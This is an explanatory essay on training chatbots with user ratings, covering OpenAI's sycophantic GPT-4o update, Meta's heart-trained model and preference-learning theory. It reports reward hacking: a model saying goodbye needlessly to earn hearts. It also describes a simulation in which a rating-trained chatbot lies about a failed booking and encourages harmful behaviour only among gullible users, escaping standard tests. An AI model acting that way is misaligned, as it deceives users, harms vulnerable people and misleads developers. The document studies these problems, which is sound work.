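The contexts in which a developer asks for ratings can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a coding assistant's quick fixes satisfy 80% of users who rate them immediately, but only 55% of those who rate them the next day, after running the code. A more careful assistant satisfies 70% at both times. If half the rating requests appear immediately and half the next day, the careful assistant scores higher, at 70% against 67.5%. If three-quarters appear immediately, the quick one scores higher, at about 74% against 70%. Randomising the timing lets the developer see this difference, but they still have to decide whether the first impression or the next day's rating should count for more.

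## What has happened when models were trained on these answers?

A model trained on people's first impressions may learn to make a good first impression. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it reached all users. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

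### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, improvements to memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests). It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

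A made-up example shows how adding one signal can weaken another. Suppose the primary reward model gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of thumbs ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the frank answer wins. If thumbs ratings get 40% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the primary reward model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It launched the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

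The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that goes further than OpenAI's own account. Four of the employees said that test users had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The investigation also reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's public account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would be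 necessary to measure how much that signal contributed.

The thumbs signal added in April can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. But earlier versions may have learned from thumbs ratings in some other way. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes these ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

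### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, in a longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These promises mostly concern release decisions and leave it largely unclear whether OpenAI trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

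OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't say what changed, or whether thumbs still count as a reward. It also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. But if the four employees are right, the April version also did well on daily returns, so that measure would not have caught the problem.

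Some users wanted the agreeable model. Fortune (2026) reported that people protested when OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o every day.

### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

Training can turn a weak preference among users into a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs in a share *p* of its answers, and the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by Δ. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the share after training, *p*′, satisfies

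$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If users pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula makes Δ about 0.2. A model that starts out agreeing with 20% of false beliefs will agree with 23% after light training (β = 1), 41% after stronger training (β = 5) and 65% when β is 10. The users' preference is 55 to 45 throughout.

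If a model never agrees with false beliefs, *p* is zero and training has no sycophancy to amplify. If correcting answers score higher on average, light training makes the model less sycophantic, but strong training can still make it more sycophantic if a few agreeing answers get extremely high scores. Choosing the best of several answers has the same effect as reinforcement learning, and the effect grows with the number of answers. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To do this, the developer would need a reliable way to recognise when a user's belief is false.

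Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in 12,759 votes by users of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of cases, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because users also preferred it when their factual claims were correct. But the gap of about 9 points grew to 23 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The exact figure is uncertain because some of the study's categories contain little more than 100 comparisons.

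Paid annotators favored agreeable answers much less than Arena's voters did. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 3 points in a dataset from Anthropic, and in another dataset, built to capture diverse values, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Arena's voters do both, which fits that explanation, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

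Models also become sycophantic without training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4 points. The models' developers used published preference datasets, not thumbs from a product, so the result doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. But it suggests that a company could stop training on thumbs and still have a sycophantic model.

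### Meta's chatbot trained on hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts is easier to interpret than OpenAI's update because Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI's language model that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts received. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
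|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, the gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person may give several hearts. The larger gain is almost certainly real, but the smaller one could be due to chance.

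Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. They measured it with the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and no users judged helpfulness directly. Percentage changes in these scores don't mean much, because only the gaps between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions were the same for every message, annotators would prefer the first version's answer to the last version's about 56% of the time, and to the middle version's 52% of the time. The loss is noticeable, but smaller than "16% less helpful" suggests.

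The version with the most weight on hearts also showed reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. People often give hearts at the end of a chat, and the model began ending chats for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

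The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of such messages rose by about 2 percentage points in the last version. If each drew twice the usual hearts, total hearts would rise by about 2%, leaving 26 of the 28 points unexplained. To account for the whole gain, a message with "bye" would have to draw about 14 times as many hearts as the average message.

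A cheerier tone is a more likely cause. The trained models used more exclamation marks, and a program that measures sentiment rated their answers as more positive. The answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters a lot. But Han and colleagues didn't test tone separately, and some of the gain may come from farewells that don't contain the word "bye", such as "Have a wonderful day!"

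### What predicted hearts can tell a developer

There is a good case for using hearts, at least for some purposes. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts came from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to get hearts. Prediction is harder once a model has trained on the predictions, because it may have learned to exploit their mistakes. The predictions still ranked the three versions correctly, but they were somewhat too high. Predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

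Another result suggests that ratings of single answers can teach a model to compare answers. Han and colleagues kept only one answer from each pair in a public set of annotators' choices, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But the annotators had judged every pair, so this experiment avoided the problem of users choosing when to respond.

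People who gave hearts more often were also more likely to return to the chatbot. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions on their first day with Meta AI to whether they were active again 8 to 14 days later. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down.

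A difference of ten percentage points is large when the average is 0.1%. It might separate someone who gives one heart in ten messages from someone who gives none. The 28% gain in the live test raised the overall rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the regression would predict a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of returning. Hearts may not be the cause, since people who like a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

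None of this shows that a version that gets more hearts is better for its users. The labels record only whether someone tapped a heart, not what happened afterwards. A user who receives wrong medical advice in a kind tone may tap the heart before finding out. The reward model can learn to predict that tap perfectly without detecting the error, and Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

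Better predictions of hearts can't make up for a weak correlation between hearts and benefit to people. Suppose that, across versions of a chatbot, predicted hearts correlate at 0.95 with actual hearts, and actual hearts correlate at 0.3 with how much the version benefits people. The correlation between predicted hearts and benefit could then be anywhere from about zero to 0.58. If Meta's predictions matched actual hearts exactly, it would be 0.3.

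Returning to a chatbot is not clearly a sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because people who were already struggling used it more, but even then a developer would be wrong to count their visits as success.

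### When only a few users can be manipulated

Before either company published its results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had used simulations to study a worse possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had language models play users and rate their conversations with a chatbot, a small Llama model. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the updated version.

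In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, approved when the chatbot supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

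Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues tried a version in which only 2% did. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. It still singled out the 2% when their descriptions contained clues other than gullibility.

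This happens because the model can earn good ratings from both groups by treating them differently, and the 98% never see the harmful answers. Developers might not see them either, since a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no users from the 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

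The simulation shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real users would, because the researchers chose the number of such users in advance. Since then, OpenAI and Meta have shown that training on real users' approval can change a model's behaviour, but the changes they describe are milder and affect users in general rather than singling out vulnerable people.

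That is weak reassurance, since OpenAI had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. These cases don't show that training on thumbs ratings was responsible, and the withdrawn update was available for only a few days.

Later research shows that models adapt to the person they are talking to. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, the models wrongly agreed about 7 percentage points more often than without it. The models had not been trained on these users' ratings, so a product that remembers its users could have this problem even if it never trains on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it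 has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Learning from complaints

People can praise a chatbot for many reasons, but a complaint usually means something went wrong. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train on dissatisfaction, using conversations that people had shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. GPT-4 labeled the conversations for signs of user satisfaction and dissatisfaction, using criteria it had derived from other conversations with thumbs ratings. It labeled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

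The method gives the model in training a reply that a user complained about, along with the complaint, and asks it to write a better one. Training then makes the new reply more likely and the old one less likely. The updated model writes the next round of replies, so the good examples improve as the model does.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to difficult requests from real users. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a model with 14 billion rose from 55.1 to 58.4. A rival method, which used replies that had satisfied users as the good examples, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds.

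It's unclear how much of the gain came from the users' complaints. The replies in these conversations came from old versions of ChatGPT, so copying them could hurt a newer model and moving away from them could help it, regardless of what users thought of them. The method also worked on a dataset with no user complaints, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The larger model gained 7.6% there, compared with 6.0% on the real conversations.

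A comparison by Liu and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They had a stronger model write new answers, either to requests that had led to complaints or to random ones, and trained two small models on the results. Training on answers to random requests gave slightly better WildBench scores in three of four comparisons and a clearly better score in the fourth. Showing the stronger model the users' complaints mostly helped on short questions, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four comparisons. One possible reason is that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated, and a model that learns to guess at such wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

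Training on praise can reward answers that developers are trying to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model when it didn't refuse an inappropriate request. In conversations from the Arena website, some people used praise to encourage a model to break its safety rules.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They asked two models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. A language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its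 judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. But complaints also helped when the researchers had deliberately put errors into the answers, and in those cases the model's judgments agreed strongly with the human check.

Grading answers with a language model, as is usual, can hide this benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model compare revisions in cases where only the model that saw the complaint had fixed the problem. The grader preferred the corrected revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. WildBench also uses a language model for grading, so Liu and colleagues may have underestimated what complaints can teach. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision, and a model that can correct an answer after reading a complaint won't necessarily give other people better answers after training on that complaint.

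Many complaints shouldn't change the answers other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and by their automatic check only 48% did. If someone gets a pasta recipe and then says she wanted a vegan one, the chatbot should change her recipe, but it shouldn't start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

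## Does approving an answer show what a person values?

One cook's wish for a vegan recipe, however sincere, is weak evidence of what other cooks want. Even if every other problem were solved, and all users responded, read carefully and ignored the screen layout, a developer would have an accurate record of what people approved of but would still need several more steps to work out what they value.

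### From a tap to a value

Take a woman who has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot to write a message for her. It drafts a cutting one, and she gives it a thumbs up. A developer could draw four conclusions, each bolder than the last:

- **Approval now.** She likes this draft.
- **Preference between these answers.** She would pick it over a gentler draft.
- **Reflective preference.** She would still pick it after hearing her sister's side and sleeping on it.
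- **Value.** She cares more about speaking her mind than about keeping the peace, and would want the same kind of help if she fell out with a colleague.

Inferring a preference from her approval assumes that she would have rated the gentler draft lower, although she never saw it. Comparison mode avoids this guess by showing both drafts, but ratings and choices don't always agree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 finding by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people may choose one option but give a higher numerical rating to the one they rejected.

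Treating a preference as a reflective preference assumes that more facts and more time wouldn't change the person's mind. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, looked at how often people change their minds. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate their chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate them again when they opened an email that seemed related, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 chats with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another read several papers after a chat about a school project and raised his ratings.

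This evidence is weak because the drop in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with five qualities tested, there is about a one-in-five chance of at least one such result by luck. Everyone also went through the same procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of later events from the effect of answering a second time. The study does show that people can revise a rating within two days, and that some do so because they have checked the answer.

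A developer who infers a value from a reflective preference assumes they know the reason for the choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without explaining why one is better. The woman might prefer the cutting draft because she values frankness, because her sister ignores anything milder, or because she wants to end the relationship. Each reason implies different help in a quarrel with a colleague, and her choice doesn't show which one she had.

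### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to work out a person's goals without extra assumptions. An observer sees only the person's actions, which they treat as the product of two hidden things: what the person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

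Here are two explanations of the woman's choice:

- She wants the cutting draft and chooses well, so she picks the cutting draft.
- She wants the gentle draft and always chooses the opposite of what she wants, so she picks the cutting draft.

The second explanation is absurd, but no observation can rule it out, because it predicts the same behaviour as the first in every situation. The proof also shows that, for any goal, some planner would turn that goal into exactly the behaviour observed.

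The Bradley–Terry formula has the same problem once it includes a number β for how reliably people choose what they want:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If users pick A 69% of the time, A's score could be 0.8 higher than the other answer's with β = 1. It could also be 8 higher with β = 0.1, meaning users have a strong preference but choose very erratically, or 0.8 lower with β = −1, meaning they tend to choose what they don't want. The standard formula simply sets β to 1. Telling an inattentive user from one with a weak preference is a mild case of the same problem.

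Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists usually do when several explanations fit the facts equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the absurd explanation is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations may be simpler still. "She wants nothing and just behaves like this" requires only a description of her behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. They argue for this last point but don't prove it, and all their results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language.

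What they call normative assumptions can help. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, which is how a friend can tell that the woman wrote to her sister in anger. A developer could assume that people choose what they want more often than not, which rules out the explanation that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. The developer could also give more weight to choices people make with more information, or treat regret as a sign of a mistake.

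Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, known as resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI system that assumed this would learn more from a slow decision than from a hasty one, and could recognise when a plan had failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem identified by Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply. Even if resource rationality works, it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because people's behaviour alone could never confirm the assumption.

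The practical risk is that a reward model will treat people's consistent errors as preferences. If people regularly pick flattering answers and later regret it, the model learns to score flattering answers highly.

### When there may be no settled opinion to find

So far, the woman has known what she wants, but survey researchers have long doubted that people always do. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions three times over four years. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. Converse later called such answers "non-attitudes".

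Converse tested the idea that people either had a fixed opinion or were guessing. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, and their second answer should not help predict their third. This held almost exactly on one question, about power and housing, and approximately on the others, where a few people seemed to have really changed their minds.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed instead that most people are torn on most political issues and answer with whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. On this view, people who change their answers may care a lot about the issue but have good reasons on both sides.

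The reasons behind users' choices matter to a developer. Suppose 60% of users choose a frank answer over a gentle one. If 60% firmly want frankness and 40% firmly want gentleness, the developer should find out which kind of user the product is serving. If 20% want frankness and the other 80% don't care and pick at random, frankness suits nearly everyone. If every user wants both, and frankness comes to mind first 60% of the time, the chatbot would do better to ask what the user needs today. The reward model learns the same score gap of about 0.4 in all three cases.

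Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable opinions in two public datasets of people's judgments about AI. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

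The researchers examined 44 cases in which the score changed even though the exchange was identical. They judged that 25 were non-attitudes and that in 14 the person had constructed a preference on the spot, for example by valuing the answer's balance one day and disliking its evasiveness another. But these labels depend on the researchers' view of the content, such as whether anyone could have a real preference about a greeting.

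Wording mattered in the other dataset, PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Less consistent people also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, so inconsistency doesn't always average out. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores.

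These figures also suggest that most judgments contain real information, since people were roughly consistent in 80% of the PRISM cases and 71% of the reworded ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that an unstable preference can be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that.

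Zaller later qualified his account of public opinion, writing that it had overlooked attitudes that are less conventional and harder to shape. Users probably have firm views on whether code should run or a recipe should be vegan. They are less likely to have a ready answer to whether a chatbot should comfort or challenge them, and that question is closer to what people usually mean by values.

### What Claude's users approved of

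The best large-scale evidence on the gap between approval and values comes from the study of rated Claude interactions by Sharma and colleagues. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, and ask whether a chat could pull someone away from theirs. A Claude model checked more than 500,000 of these interactions for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The chat could leave the user with a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that strangers are spying on them.
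- **Distorted value judgments.** The user lets the AI decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the AI wrote word for word.

Chats with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average chat. In chats with signs that the distortion had really happened, approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own.

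Regret probably explains the difference. Some users who had sent the AI's messages came back and wrote, for example, that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators without seeing a reason to blame the chatbot.

This makes it harder to learn reflective preferences by asking people again later. The woman who sent the cutting message may find out from her sister's reaction that it was a mistake, but someone who wrongly believes that their neighbours are spying on them may be just as pleased with the chatbot a month later. A reflective preference requires the relevant facts as well as time, and the chatbot may be the reason the person doesn't have those facts. Measuring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing its GPT-4o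 update, would not reveal this kind of harm.

The study has important limits:

- **No counterfactual ratings.** Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a safer answer to the same message. People may have liked the risky chats because they were long, warm and about something important, and they might have liked a more careful answer even better.
- **Ratings of whole chats.** The researchers treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation, so they can't tell whether users approved of the part that carried the risk.
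- **Self-selected users.** Someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.
- **Regret counted twice.** The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret. People who express regret are likely to tap thumbs down, so the low approval in this group is partly a result of how they defined it.

A risk of distortion also doesn't always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which can be entirely beneficial. A user who asks for a complete script may know exactly what they want to say and only need help wording it. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case users' approval might match their considered preferences.

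Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude chats from December 2025, 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Risks in general were more common in chats about topics where values matter most. About 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In another experiment, the team tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. This made little difference to how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment, so the reward model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor penalised them. The conversations were artificial and the automatic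 grading was noisy, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

### Whose preference does a reward model learn?

Even if each response did reveal what one person values, a reward model would still have to combine millions of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when people's choices depend on something the model can't see, such as their income, their mood or what they think "helpful" means. They call this hidden context. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by a voting rule known as the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against each of the others. With *n* possible answers,

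$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, and that users see every pair of answers equally often.

Suppose people ask a chatbot what it thinks of their business plan, and it can give a blunt, balanced or vague answer. Sixty percent of these users prefer the blunt answer, then the balanced one, then the vague one. The other 40 percent prefer the balanced answer, then the vague one, then the blunt one.

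| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against balanced | Wins against vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives the balanced answer the highest score, about 0.3 above the blunt one. It predicts that 58% of users will prefer the balanced answer to the blunt one, but only 40% do. More data wouldn't correct the mistake, because a single score per answer can't reproduce all three results.

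If the chatbot never produced vague answers, the blunt answer would win by 60% to 40%. So an answer that nobody likes best can change which of the other two wins. The developer also affects the result by choosing which answers to compare and how often.

The balanced answer may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the users didn't vote for a compromise, and the developer may not know that the training method favours one. Under the Borda count, users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the vague answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's count would fall to 40%, the vague answer's would rise to 50%, and their favourite would win with 60%.

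Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% each gain 20 points because it helps them afford college. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users would prefer an answer that leaves it out. A thumbs-up button has the same weakness, because a life-changing answer and a mildly useful one each get one tap.

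They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But if people's disagreements are the same kind of random variation around every answer, the ranking learned from pooled comparisons will generally match the ranking by average benefit. This may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is about one answer and varies with income.

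Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that a hidden factor is dividing people. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model detected the conflict even though the data didn't show which standard applied to each pair. They also tested prompts designed to get around safety rules. One version that scored answers by the bottom of their range favoured harmful answers to these prompts in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

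The method can't show who disagrees or who is right. Scoring by the bottom of the range makes sense when the hidden disagreement is about safety, but it could steer a chatbot away from an answer that a few people badly need and most find mildly annoying.

### Should an AI system aim to satisfy preferences?

The Pell Grant example can also support learning from users. An annotator from a wealthy family may not think of the grant, but a student who needs it will recognise a useful answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard the company has set, such as harmlessness, rather than report their own preferences. A developer who wants to know what serves users has good reason to ask the users themselves, especially as they can find out whether the advice worked.

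There is also a moral argument for relying on user feedback, which is that if users don't decide what is good for them, someone else will. Even Sharma and colleagues, whose results show how misleading approval can be, believe that people must discover their values for themselves and oppose training AI on a fixed list of good values. Defenders of user feedback can also choose their signals carefully. Han and colleagues say that an ideal signal should track long-term satisfaction and be plentiful and easy to interpret.

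Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the goal, whoever supplies them. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a single score loses this structure. Some values are also hard to trade against each other. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may find neither option better, but also not think the two are equally good. A reward model has to give each option a number, so either one scores higher or both score the same.

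Changing preferences create another difficulty. If someone changes their mind because they learned something, an AI system can try to predict what they would want if they were better informed. But people also change by taking up an art, adopting a new way of life or getting used to bad conditions. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot's praise may sincerely want more of it, even after thinking it over. It isn't clear whether the chatbot should serve the person they were before or the person they are now. If the chatbot's goal is to satisfy preferences, it could also succeed by making them easier to satisfy.

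Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to be a good assistant by standards that the people it affects have agreed on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user values, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuse to harm others. It would treat people's approval as information about what matters to them, not as its target. They accept that learning a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

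One reply is that somebody has to define a good assistant, and the obvious way is to ask people. Their answers would also depend on wording and context, and some people would have no settled view. But they would be judging what a good assistant would do, rather than whether they liked an answer. The woman who liked the cutting draft might agree that a good assistant would have asked whether she wanted to wait until morning. People can recognise good help that they didn't enjoy, and a thumbs up for the draft gives them no way to say so.

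Another reply is that a company could use its standard for a good assistant to overrule its users. This is a real risk, and including respect for users' choices in the standard only helps if the company follows it. But learning from approval doesn't remove the company's influence, because the company decides which answers people see and its product can shape what they come to like.

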